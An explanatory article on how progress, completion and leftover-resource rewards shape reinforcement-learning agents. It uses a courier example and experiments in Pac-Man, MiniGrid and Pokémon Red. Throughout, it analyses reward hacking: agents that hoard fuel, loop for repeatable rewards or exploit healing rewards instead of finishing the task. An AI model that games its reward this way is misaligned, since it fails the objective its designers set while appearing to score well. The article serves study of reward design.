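# Progress, completion and leftover-resource rewards in reinforcement learning: how they shape and distort an agent's behaviour

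## Goal-reaching agents and the three kinds of added reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a game, a simulated robot or a chemical plant. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation (the state) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is called its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Many tasks end when the agent wins, crashes or runs out of time. One attempt from start to end is called an episode.

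The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode, in which later rewards usually count for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it in essence as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that takes 15 steps to reach is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps is worth 0.84. Discounting therefore favours quick solutions even before anyone pays the agent for speed. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Where designers know the length of an episode in advance, they can set γ to 1 and simply add the rewards up.

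A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Every problem with finitely many states and actions has at least one optimal policy that involves no randomness, so in a small game one can find the best policy by comparing fixed plans. Training is not guaranteed to find an optimal policy. Murphy explains that policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the policy in the direction that raises the return, provably converge for many common kinds of policy, but only to a local optimum. No small change improves such a policy, though a quite different one may have a much higher return.

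The gap can be large in practice. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the best experience that agents generated during training with the average performance of the policies they learned, and found the best experience two to three times better. In a game with random events, the best run can be partly due to luck, so the ratio probably overstates the gap. Still, the agents had often done well and then failed to learn to do it again. Exploration bonuses, which are also additions to the reward, widened the gap.

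### A courier with twenty units of fuel

In an invented game, a courier starts at square 0 of a long straight street with 20 units of fuel. At each step it can drive one square forward or back, which burns one unit, or park. Checkpoints stand at squares 3, 6 and 9, and the exit is at square 12. The episode ends when the courier reaches the exit, parks or burns its last unit (arriving on the last unit counts). The true objective, meaning what the designer wants, is for the courier to reach the exit. The state consists of the courier's square, its remaining fuel and the checkpoints it has passed.

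If the designer rewards the agent only for reaching the exit, the reward is sparse. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) describes two difficulties with sparse rewards. All failed attempts have the same return, so nothing guides the search until the agent first reaches the goal by chance. After that, the agent still has to work out which of its actions led to the reward, a problem called credit assignment. According to *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025), only a handful of studies define reward sparsity, let alone justify treating it as a problem.

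The first difficulty can be severe. An untrained courier that picks each of its three actions with equal probability reaches the exit in about one episode in 115,000. Much of this is due to the option to park. Without it, a courier that chose forward or back by a coin toss would reach the exit about once in 139 episodes. Suppose a successful run uses all 20 units, 16 on forward moves and 4 on backward ones. A learning rule that makes every action in a successful run more likely strengthens the four wasted moves along with the useful ones. Averaging out this mistake takes many successful runs, which are rare for an untrained courier.

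Making the agent drive more randomly is a poor solution. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) argues that an agent with a short-sighted exploration strategy is unlikely ever to learn an optimal policy when actions have delayed consequences. An action that brings no immediate reward or information can still be worth taking if it leads to later opportunities to learn.

### Three payments, one formula

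Designers more often change the reward. Reward shaping means adding rewards to the task's own in order to speed up learning, and Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, describe it as a technique inspired by animal training. For an agent that has to reach a goal, a designer might use these payments:

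- a progress reward, p, for each intermediate step towards the goal, here a checkpoint, which pays once per episode;
- a completion reward, C, paid once at the goal;
- a leftover reward, λ, for each unit of a limited resource still unspent when the episode ends. Here the resource is fuel; elsewhere it may be moves, seconds or tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

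The courier's undiscounted return is then

return = p × checkpoints reached + C if the courier reaches the exit + λ × units left.

In this game C is the sparse reward, so the designer only has to decide how large to make it relative to the other two. The leftover reward in the formula is ungated, meaning the courier collects it whether or not it reaches the exit. The courier would receive a gated reward only at the exit.

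Because each move uses exactly one unit, λ × units left equals 20λ − λ × moves. An ungated leftover reward is therefore the same fixed sum for every policy, minus a penalty of λ for each move. Such penalties are common. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a grid world with a reward of +10 for entering the goal and −1 for entering any other square. If the episode can end only at the goal, the penalty pushes the agent towards it. The courier, however, can also avoid the penalty by parking.

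The base case is p = 1, C = 10 and λ = 0.1. The table gives the returns of three policies, and the last column recalculates them with λ = 2 and everything else unchanged.

| Policy | Checkpoints | Exit | Fuel left | Return, λ = 0.1 | Return, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish: drive straight to square 12 | 3 | yes | 8 | 3 + 10 + 0.8 = 13.8 | 3 + 10 + 16 = 29 |
| Stop after the checkpoints: park at square 9 | 3 | no | 11 | 3 + 0 + 1.1 = 4.1 | 3 + 0 + 22 = 25 |
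| Do nothing: park at square 0 | 0 | no | 20 | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 0 + 40 = 40 |

In the base case, reaching the exit is the best policy because an episode that ends before the agent gets there can score at most 4.1. At λ = 2, the agent does best by staying in place.

A designer who discounts future rewards and also rewards leftover fuel penalises delay twice, even when the leftover reward is small. In the base case, two wasted moves reduce the courier's leftover reward by 0.2. With γ = 0.99, arriving after 17 steps instead of 15 also reduces the discounted value of a completion reward of 10 by about 0.17.

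### Learning speed and the ranking of policies

An added reward can change how fast the agent learns and which policy scores best. People often confuse these two effects because the same added reward can produce both.

In the base case, the progress reward mainly affects how fast the courier learns. The random courier reaches the first checkpoint in about one episode in 18, so it has something to learn from within a few dozen attempts. Once it drives to square 3 reliably, the next checkpoint is again three squares away, and so is each later target. If the courier masters each leg before it starts the next, p roughly turns one search at odds of one in 115,000 into four searches at about one in 18. The best policy stays the same, because a courier that finishes passes all three checkpoints, so p adds 3 to its return, the same amount it adds for a courier that parks at square 9.

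Raising λ to 2, by contrast, leaves the exit as hard to find as before and gives the agent a lower return in training for finding it than for not finding it.

Writers disagree on whether "shaping" includes rewards that change the optimal policy. Ibrahim and colleagues define it as a change to the reward that improves learning without altering the optimal policy. Murphy counts any added function as shaping and warns that it can affect the optimal policy. In his example, a soccer agent rewarded for contact with the ball might learn to touch and release it repeatedly instead of trying to win. The broader definition is safer because it doesn't assume that the optimal policy is unchanged, which the designer has to establish. Potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in a number assigned to each state, leaves the best policies unchanged under stated conditions. Ordinary rewards for checkpoints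 or fuel don't guarantee this. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the balance between helping the agent learn and preserving the original objective as one of the field's central themes.

An added reward can also obstruct learning without changing the best policy. Suppose a courier has learned, in the base case, to park at square 9 for a return of 4.1. Driving one square further before parking lowers its return to 4.0, and driving two lowers it to 3.9. If it drives a third square and finishes, its return jumps to 13.8. A method that works by small adjustments can easily settle back at square 9, a local optimum, although finishing gives more than three times the return. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), which covers the control of industrial processes, describes distance-based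 rewards as a reasonable remedy for sparsity but warns that they may create artificial local optima or bias the policy towards inferior strategies.

The training curve alone does not show which of these has happened. A courier whose average return climbs from 2 to 4.1 may never have delivered anything.

### Reward hacking, hoarding and incompetence

Reward hacking means scoring highly on the training reward in a way that fails the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they describe as its first formal definition. They treat the training reward as a proxy for a true reward, and call the pair hackable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

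J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) < J_true(B),

where J is a policy's expected return. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward covers only the attic, then cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while the owner values the results at 1 and 2. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible among the sets of rooms that the robot might clean.

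This is a demanding standard, and the courier example fails it even in the base case. Let the true reward be 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. A courier that drives to the exit in one episode out of ten and parks at once in the other nine averages a proxy reward of 0.1 × 13.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.18. A courier that always parks at square 9 gets 4.1 and never reaches the exit. The two rewards rank these couriers in opposite order, although both rewards rank always reaching the exit highest. Hackability shows that some improvement in the proxy could lower the true reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that it does not settle whether the trained policy is beneficial or harmful.

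Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define hacking by its outcome instead. They start with a base policy, which is some existing way of behaving, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the states and actions that policy visits. In their traffic simulation, for instance, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy, so a merely mediocre result does not count.

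Suppose an older courier drives straight to the exit in half its episodes, scoring 29 at λ = 2, and in the other half passes the three checkpoints and then runs dry, scoring 3. Its average is (29 + 3) / 2 = 16. Training on that reward can produce a courier that never moves and scores 40, while deliveries drop from half of episodes to none. This is reward hacking on either account. The base-policy test is less useful when an agent learns from scratch, because a random courier delivers only once in 115,000 episodes and never delivering is hardly a decline from that.

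Hoarding is a narrower idea and means keeping a resource whose use would have served the true objective. Leftover fuel is not enough to show hoarding, since the courier that finishes has 8 units left and nothing further to spend them on. The courier that stays at square 0 with λ = 2 is hoarding. It is also hacking the reward, because keeping a full tank earns it more training reward than making a delivery would.

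From outside, an incompetent agent can look much like one whose reward favours staying still. An untrained courier in the base case may drive one square and park, with 19 units left and no delivery. Its return is 1.9, when 13.8 was available under the same rewards, so it does badly on both return and delivery. It could raise its return to 4.1 without delivering, by parking at square 9, but any higher return would require it to reach the exit. The motionless courier at λ = 2 already earns the highest return available, so only a change to the reward will make it move.

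The courier stuck at square 9 in the base case is harder to classify. It delivers nothing and earns its 4.1 entirely from the added rewards, but that score is far from the best possible. Skalse and colleagues observe that not all known cases of reward hacking are optimal under the proxy, because training often converges to suboptimal behaviour. A designer who has checked that finishing scores best has therefore ruled out one cause of failure, but still has to check where the trained courier stops.

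## Progress rewards: what they speed up and what they cost

In the courier's base case, checkpoints replace one very long search with four short ones. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, proved that progress rewards reduce computation in a class of goal-reaching tasks. They also found that when several routes lead to the goal, rewarded checkpoints can draw the agent onto a longer one.

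### Checkpoints that pay once

Zhai and colleagues call a state intermediate if the agent earns a positive reward for arriving there and the episode then continues. An intermediate state is one-way if the agent can visit it at most once per episode, whatever policy it follows. In Pac-Man, for example, the player has to eat all the food pellets in a maze before a ghost catches Pac-Man. Pac-Man can cross the same square many times but can eat each pellet only once. Because the state includes the pellets still on the board, Pac-Man can't return to an earlier state after eating one. The courier's checkpoints qualify too, because the state includes which ones the courier has passed.

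In a plain maze, where the state is just the agent's position, the agent can return to any square and collect any reward attached to it again. It may therefore get more reward by looping around that square than by finishing. Zhai and colleagues recommend keeping repeatable rewards small, and cite the rewards OpenAI used to train agents for the team game Dota 2. The reward was 5 points for winning and between 2.25 and 4.5 for destroying a tower, which can happen only once. It was 0.006 for gaining gold and 0.002 for gaining experience, both of which an agent can do repeatedly.

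The theory covers two layouts of one-way states. In the single-path setting, every route to the goal passes through all the intermediate states in the same order, as on the courier's street. In the multi-path setting, every route must pass through some minimum number of intermediate states, but these can differ between routes. Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player needs keys to open doors, fits the single-path setting. Most of the games Zhai and colleagues list fit only the multi-path setting. For example, in Dota 2, three towers guard each road to the enemy's base, and a team can choose which road to take.

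### Eight rounds or three

To measure the saving, Zhai and colleagues use value iteration, a standard procedure for working out how much each state is worth. Every state starts with a value of 0. Each round then updates all the states at once by the rule

V(s) ← the maximum, over the available actions, of r + γV(s′),

where r is the reward for the action and s′ is the state it leads to. The agent follows the greedy policy, which means that it always takes the action with the highest value. There is no trial and error, because the procedure starts with full knowledge of where each action leads. Zhai and colleagues count the rounds it needs before the greedy policy gets from the start to the goal.

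If the only reward is a completion reward C, the first round gives a value of C to the states one step from the goal and leaves all the others at 0. The second round gives γC to the states two steps away. After k rounds, a state at distance d from the goal has the value γ^(d−1)C if d is at most k, and 0 otherwise. The start therefore keeps a value of 0 until the number of rounds equals its distance from the goal, and until then the agent has no reason, based on these values, to prefer one first step to another.

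Zhai and colleagues give the example of a 4 × 4 grid with walls, where the shortest route from start to goal has 8 steps. With the sparse reward, value iteration needs 8 rounds. They then place two one-way intermediate states on the route, so that consecutive rewards are at most 3 steps apart. After 3 rounds, the values already lead the agent from the start to the first intermediate state, then to the second, and then to the goal, even though no information about the goal has yet reached the start.

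In any single-path task in their framework, progress rewards likewise cut the number of value iteration rounds from the total distance to the length of the longest stretch without a reward. The greedy policy still takes the shortest route, because a detour would only delay the remaining rewards. With λ = 0, the courier fits this setting, and its checkpoints cut the count from 12 rounds to 3. Checkpoints at squares 1, 2 and 3 would only cut it to 9, because they would leave a stretch of nine squares before the exit.

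Progress rewards can speed up an agent that learns by trial and error far more than these counts suggest. Value iteration examines every state in every round, so it doesn't rely on luck to find a reward. An untrained courier has to reach the reward by chance, and the probability of that falls steeply with distance.

### Several routes to the goal

When there are several routes to the goal, an agent that always heads for the nearest checkpoint may not take the shortest one, because that checkpoint may lie on a longer route. The agent still reaches the goal, because there are finitely many checkpoints and it can collect each only once. Value iteration also finds this policy quickly, needing only as many rounds as the largest distance between any state and its nearest checkpoint.

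For this argument to work, the nearest checkpoint always has to be worth more than the alternatives. Whether it is depends on γ, on the ratio of C to p, and on h, the minimum number of steps from a checkpoint to the next one or to the goal. Suppose the nearest checkpoint pays p, and another route reaches its first checkpoint one step later but then offers a further checkpoint every h steps for ever. Compared with p, the rewards on that route are worth at most

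γp(1 + γ^h + γ^2h + …) = γp / (1 − γ^h).

This is at most p if γ + γ^h ≤ 1. Under that condition, Zhai and colleagues prove that the agent goes to the nearest checkpoint if C/p is below 1/(1 − γ^h).

They also state that when γ + γ^h > 1, C/p has to lie between 1/(1 − γ^h) and (1 − γ)/γ^(1+h). As printed, this range is empty, because its lower end always exceeds its upper end in this case. The algebra in their proof does work if γ + γ^h is below 1, where the range allows somewhat larger completion rewards.

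Few practical designs meet these conditions. With γ = 0.9, the checkpoints have to be at least 22 steps apart, and at that spacing C can be only about 1.1 times p. With γ = 0.99, the minimum spacing rises to 459 steps. Zhai and colleagues stress that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an agent may well reach the goal under rewards that violate them, as it does in their experiments.

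Another of their theorems covers the last part of the route, where the agent can reach the goal without passing a further checkpoint. Let d be the distance to the goal and d′ the distance to the nearest checkpoint. If C/p is at least 1/(1 − γ^h), the agent takes the shortest path to the goal provided that

d < d′ + log[C / (p + γ^h C)] and d < d′ + h − 1,

where the logarithm has base 1/γ. For smaller ratios, (1 − γ^h)C/p replaces the expression in square brackets. Take γ = 0.9 and h = 5. If C is ten times p, the agent goes straight to the goal even when the goal is three steps further away than the nearest checkpoint. If C equals p, the theorem guarantees this only when the goal is at least nine steps closer.

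All of this assumes that the agent can still reach the goal from wherever it is, but a time limit can make that impossible. Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that has 25 steps to collect a blue flag and an orange flag. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each colour, once only, and γ is 0.9. One policy collects a blue flag after 10 steps and then runs out of time, so its discounted return is 0.9⁹ = 0.39. Another collects the orange flag after 16 steps and a blue one 4 steps later, so its return is 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹ = 0.34. The policy that never finishes the task has the higher return, even though neither reward can be collected twice. An extra reward of 0.35 for completing the task would be just enough to reverse the order.

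### Pac-Man with four sets of rewards

Zhai and colleagues tested progress rewards in a version of Pac-Man with one ghost, which always takes the shortest path to the player. They trained the agents with Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much each action is worth in each state. The reward was always 10 for winning and -10 for losing, and they varied only the rewards for eating a pellet and for surviving a step. Each win rate in the table is an average over 1,000 test games, 100 from each of ten repetitions of the experiment.

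| Food reward | Survival reward | 100 training episodes | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5% | 33.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1% | 57.8% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0% | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 7.7% | 12.9% |

After 1,000 episodes, agents with a food reward of 1 won 78.0% of games, while agents without a food reward won 0.6%. After 2,500 episodes, the agents without it had nearly caught up, so in this game the food reward mostly saved training time. That saving may matter more in larger mazes or with more ghosts, where Zhai and colleagues found that agents generally needed more training to reach a similar win rate.

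Raising the food reward to 10 made each pellet worth as much as a victory, but the agents still learned to win. Pac-Man must eat every pellet to win, so a winning policy also collects every food reward. Large progress rewards are much less risky when the agent must collect all of them to finish.

By contrast, when the agent received 1 point for each step it survived, it concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and the ghost eventually caught it. The agent can keep collecting a survival reward until the game ends, so winning stops the reward. If the agent could dodge for ever, its discounted survival rewards would total 1/(1 − γ). This equals 10 at γ = 0.9, the same as the reward for winning, and is more at any higher γ.

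The survival reward may have changed the best policy to one that loses, or it may have made a winning policy much slower to learn. The experiment does not show which, because the agents never learned to dodge forever and their win rate was still rising when training stopped, from 2.2% after 1,500 episodes to 12.9% after 2,500. In either case, a designer who added the reward to help the agent live long enough to finish would have had far better results without it.

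### Keys, doors and detours

The theory assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes, which is not true of Pac-Man. To match that assumption more closely, Zhai and colleagues used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In a 7 × 7 maze with a single path, reaching the goal gave a reward of 10, and some squares along the way gave 1 each, once per episode. In a 9 × 9 grid called 3-Door, locked doors blocked three paths to the goal. Reaching the goal also gave 10, and picking up a key or opening a door gave 2. They trained 100 Q-learning agents for each entry in their results and tested each agent once.

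In the maze, all 100 agents with progress rewards reached the goal after 36 training episodes, compared with 10 of the 100 that had only the completion reward. In 3-Door, 90 agents with progress rewards succeeded after 40 episodes, compared with 3 that had only the completion reward. By 160 episodes, 74 of the agents with only the completion reward were succeeding. DQN, A2C and PPO, which use neural networks, also learned faster with progress rewards.

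A third grid, 4-Door, shows a drawback that can come with the faster learning. Its shortest path has 12 steps and the fewest doors, while a longer path has more keys and doors and so offers more reward. All the agents received a reward of 2 for each key or door. One group also received 10 at the goal, and another received 1,000. The table gives the average number of steps the agents took when tested.

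| Training episodes | Steps, C = 10 | Steps, C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95.5 | 84.4 |
| 150 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| 750 | 22.9 | 19.4 |
| 1,550 | 23.4 | 13.0 |
| 3,150 | 24.0 | 12.2 |

With C = 10, the agents settled on a 24-step path that collected 12 points from keys and doors. With C = 1,000, they ended up close to the shortest path and collected about 4 points on the way, but they took a longer route first. After 150 episodes, all 100 agents reached the goal, in 22.5 steps on average, and this average took more than a thousand further episodes to fall to 13. If a designer had stopped training once every agent succeeded, the agents would still have been taking the detour.

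The discount factor explains why the larger completion reward shortened the path. At γ = 0.9, a completion reward C of 1,000 is worth 1,000 × 0.9¹¹ = 314 at the end of a 12-step path and 1,000 × 0.9²³ = 89 at the end of a 24-step path. The additional keys and doors on the long path add at most 8 points, too few to make up the difference. If C is 10, the completion reward is worth 3.1 on the short path and 0.9 on the long one, and the additional rewards can outweigh the gap. Without discounting, the long path would earn more in both cases, by 1,012 to 1,004 when C is 1,000. A leftover reward for unused steps could also favour the short path. Without discounting, it would have to exceed 8/12, or about 0.67 per step, because the long path earns 8 more points but takes 12 more steps.

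The shortest path in 4-Door has only 12 steps, so the keys and doors are far fewer than 22 steps apart. The agents still learned to reach the goal with the same discount factor of 0.9. The speed-up therefore extends well beyond the cases the theorems cover, at least in small grids where no action has a random outcome.

### Four progress rewards in Pokémon Red

Longer games need more kinds of progress reward, and each kind has its own side effects. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Pleines, Addis and colleagues trained agents on a 1996 Game Boy role-playing game. The player explores a large map and catches creatures called Pokémon, which gain levels by battling. The player progresses by defeating the leaders of eight gyms. The agents attempted roughly the first fifth of the game, up to the end of Cerulean City, where the second gym is.

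An episode starts with a budget of 10,240 button presses, and every completed event adds 2,048. The discount factor is 0.997. The reward is the sum of four parts:

| Reward | What it pays |
|---|---|
| Event | 2 for each completed event, such as an important battle or a step in a quest |
| Navigation | 0.005 for each map coordinate that the agent visits for the first time in the episode |
| Healing | 2.5 × the share of its full health that a Pokémon regains, added up over the team |
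| Level | 0.5 × the smaller of L and 22 + (L − 22)/4, where L is the sum of the team's levels |

The agent gets no separate reward for reaching the end of Cerulean City or for leaving steps unused. One event earns as much reward as 400 new coordinates. Healing a single Pokémon from almost no health to full gives a reward of nearly 2.5, more than an event does.

The level reward is 0.5 for each level until the team's levels add up to 22, and 0.125 for each level after that. Pleines and colleagues chose 22 as a reasonable strength for facing Misty, the leader of the second gym. They wanted the agent to build up a team early on but not to keep fighting wild Pokémon just to gain levels, which players call grinding. An event is worth as much as four extra levels below the threshold and sixteen above it.

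The researchers removed the rewards one at a time to see what each contributed, and also tried a navigation reward ten times as large. They trained each version five times. The baseline agent starts with the water Pokémon Squirtle, and Brock leads the first gym.

| Agent | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty | Coordinates visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99% | 85% | 27% | 4,275 |
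| No navigation reward | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35 |
| Navigation reward × 10 | 4% | 0% | 0% | 3,284 |
| No healing reward | 99% | 91% | 7% | 5,637 |
| No level reward | 95% | 79% | 31% | 4,560 |

Results varied a lot between training runs, particularly for Misty, where the baseline's standard deviation is about as large as its average, so the differences between 27% and 31%, or between 85% and 91%, are too small to interpret. The effects of the navigation reward are far larger than these differences.

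### Paying an agent to explore

Without a navigation reward, the agent hardly left its starting place and visited 35 coordinates on average, although it could still earn the event reward. When the navigation reward was ten times the usual rate, 40 new coordinates were worth as much reward as an event, and the agent did almost nothing but explore. It avoided battles and menus to save steps for walking, yet it visited fewer new coordinates than the baseline agent. The player must beat Brock to reach most of the map, and every completed event extends the episode, so an agent that skips battles probably runs out of both time and new places to explore.

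Peter Whidden, one of the co-authors, had run into a different problem in his earlier work on the game. He describes it in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes by Dharna, Lu and colleagues. His first reward function rewarded the agent for seeing new screens. At each step, the program compared a reduced image of the screen with those it had stored. If none was similar enough, it stored the new image and rewarded the agent.

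This got the agent out of the starting room and into the town, where it stopped exploring. It stayed in an area with animated water and flowers, and people walking about. Their combinations kept producing screens that the program counted as new, and collecting those rewards was much easier than travelling to the next town. Whidden fixed this by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new.

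The animations kept producing new screens, so the agent could earn reward while standing still, even though the reward looked one-way because each stored screen counted only once. Map coordinates are safer to reward because there is a fixed number of them and the agent has to move to reach the next one. If the reward for them is too large, it can still distract the agent from everything else, as happened with the tenfold navigation reward.

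### Healing, levels and the first Pokémon

The healing reward produced the clearest exploit. When the agent's starting Pokémon was Bulbasaur, it learned to fight wild Zubats in the cave before Cerulean City. Bulbasaur and Zubat each have a move that drains health from the opponent, so both kept recovering and the battles became nearly endless. Each time Bulbasaur recovered, the agent earned a healing reward. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a Pokémon Center to be healed, which earned another. These agents healed about 399 times per episode, compared with 13 times for the baseline, and none of them reached Cerulean City. After Pleines and colleagues removed the healing reward, 26% did.

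Some agents with other starting conditions found a milder version: they fought wild Pokémon near their home town and returned to the player's mother for healing. But for most of them, removing the healing reward did not improve results overall. The baseline agent visited a Pokémon Center about 19 times per episode with the reward and almost never without it. A player whose whole team faints restarts from the last center visited, or from home if there was none, so agents without the reward had to walk back from home after each of their nine or ten defeats.

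The level reward seems to have done little of what Pleines and colleagues intended. Without it, the agent completed slightly more milestones on average, 4.6 compared with 4.2 for the baseline, and its strongest Pokémon reached almost exactly the same level, about 27.5. The team, however, shrank from 3.5 Pokémon to 1.6. The reward adds up levels across the team, so catching another Pokémon raises it at once. Pleines and colleagues suggest that without this reward the agent could concentrate on events, many of which are battles that raise levels anyway.

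In one variant, the agent chose its first Pokémon itself. It consistently picked Charmander, a fire type, although Squirtle is the most effective choice against Brock. Charmander was the closest, while Squirtle took one more button press to reach and Bulbasaur took two more. Picking any of them immediately earns an event reward and a level reward. At γ = 0.997, waiting one step for an event reward of 2 reduces its value by 0.006. Beating Brock takes more than 3,000 steps, and from that distance the same reward has a present value of only about 0.0002. Saving a single button press at the beginning therefore outweighs any advantage Squirtle brings in the battle. Kwon and colleagues' robot took the nearer flag because of the same preference for early rewards, which here affects the agent's choice even though every option gives the same reward.

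None of the agents reached the third gym. A small tree blocks the way, and to cut it down the player must obtain a particular item, teach its move to a suitable Pokémon and use that move in front of the tree. Nothing earlier in the game requires any of this. Pleines and colleagues think a further reward for these steps would be necessary, but warn that it could create new exploits.

### Paying for movement

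In a later project, *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) covered a much shorter part of the game. They trained separate agents to leave the player's house, to find tall grass and to win the first battle against a rival. The exploration rewards include 1 point for moving to a new tile, 10 for entering another map and 20 for reaching tall grass. Agents also receive 0.2 for each unit of distance moved, even over tiles they have already visited. In early trials, agents collected small movement rewards by pacing between two tiles.

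Mudireddy and Patibandla responded by penalising the agent for visiting a tile too often, repeating patterns of button presses and returning to the same small area. Large penalties made training collapse, so they cut the penalties to roughly a tenth of their original size. They counted an episode as a loop if the agent visited one position more than 10 times or the detector for repeated button presses was triggered more than 20 times. Loops fell from 41.2% of 1,000 episodes to 4.7%.

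This count uses much the same signals as the penalties, so its fall is unsurprising. The fall does not show how many more agents completed their task as a result, and Mudireddy and Patibandla give no completion rates from before the change. With the full system, the agents left the house in about 65% of episodes, reached tall grass in about 60% and won the battle in about half.

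## Collecting progress rewards without finishing

The agents in *PokeRL* that paced between two tiles could collect a reward repeatedly, but they could finish the task only once. Whether repeating or finishing gives the higher return depends on the size of the rewards, how long each takes to reach and how heavily the agent discounts future rewards.

### What a loop is worth

Suppose an agent can go round a loop of k steps and collect a reward r at the end of each circuit. The rewards arrive after k steps, 2k steps, 3k steps and so on. If the agent never stops, its return is

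L = r(γ^k + γ^2k + γ^3k + …) = rγ^k / (1 − γ^k).

If it heads for the goal instead and arrives after T steps, its return is

F = γ^T C + P,

where P is the discounted value of the progress rewards it meets on the way. Finishing is better only if F exceeds L, which means that

C > (L − P) / γ^T.

Suppose an agent earns r = 1 for each circuit of a loop, which takes k = 10 steps, or C = 10 for finishing the task, which takes T = 100 steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, and ignoring any progress rewards on the way to the finish, looping indefinitely is worth about 9.5 and finishing about 3.7. The completion reward would have to exceed about 26 to make finishing the better choice.

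Going round a few times before finishing is no better as a compromise. An agent that makes n circuits and then heads for the goal has a return of

(1 − γ^nk)L + γ^nk F,

which is a weighted average of L and F. Five circuits followed by the goal are worth 5.95 in the example. As long as L is larger than F, every further circuit raises the return, so the best policy never finishes.

Changing the discount factor does not rescue this design, as the table shows for the same loop and goal.

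| γ | Endless loop | Finishing, C = 10 | C needed for finishing to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.0003 | about 20,000 |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.06 | 252 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 3.7 | 25.8 |
| 0.999 | 99.5 | 9.0 | 110 |

A low γ reduces the value of the distant goal far more than that of the loop, while a high γ preserves the value of both the goal and hundreds of future circuits. When the distance to the goal is ten times the length of one circuit, the required C is lowest near γ = 0.99 and never falls below 25.8.

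Progress rewards on the way to the goal help more. If the route also gives a reward of 1 every ten steps, P is about 6.0 and the condition simplifies to C > L, so a completion reward of 10 is just enough. If the progress rewards stop halfway to the goal, the agent faces a long stretch without reward, which makes a loop near the start more attractive.

Risk, by contrast, raises the completion reward needed to make finishing worthwhile. If an attempt on the goal succeeds only one time in a hundred and otherwise ends the episode with nothing, the completion reward in the original example has to be a hundred times as large, about 2,600. An agent that is still bad at the last part of a task may therefore earn more by looping, even if a skilled agent would earn more by finishing under the same rewards.

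A hard limit on time or fuel changes the comparison again. Without discounting, an agent that finishes gives up only the circuits it could have completed in those T steps, so C + P has to exceed rT/k, which is 10 in the example. A C slightly above 10 gets the agent to the goal, but only at the last possible moment. The courier would behave the same way if its checkpoints gave a reward on every arrival. It could score 9.1 without finishing by shuttling between squares 2 and 3 until its fuel ran low. It could score 17 by shuttling four times and then using its last unit of fuel to reach the exit, compared with 13.8 for driving straight there. It would still deliver, but only after eight wasted moves.

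### A bicycle and two boats

An early example of looping comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then to balance it while driving to a goal. As researchers usually tell the story, an early version of the reward function rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so the agent drove in circles.

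Such a reward is risky because the agent can earn more by circling than by reaching the goal. Suppose it earns 1 for each metre by which it gets closer to a goal 1,000 metres away, with no penalty for moving away. Riding straight there earns 1,000. Riding round a circle 60 metres across earns about 60 per circuit, because the bicycle approaches the goal on one half of the circle. After 17 circuits, or about 3.2 kilometres of riding, the bicycle has earned more than it would have by riding straight to the goal.

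That calculation leaves out discounting. If each metre takes one step and γ is 0.99, the straight ride is worth more than twice as much as endless circling, because it earns reward faster from the start. An agent that circles here has learned a poor policy, perhaps because it can't yet steer straight without falling over. Penalising each metre the agent moves away from the goal removes the incentive to circle in either case, since the rewards and penalties over a complete circle then sum to zero before discounting.

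The best-known case is the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* explains that the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. The company's researchers had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, so they used it as the reward.

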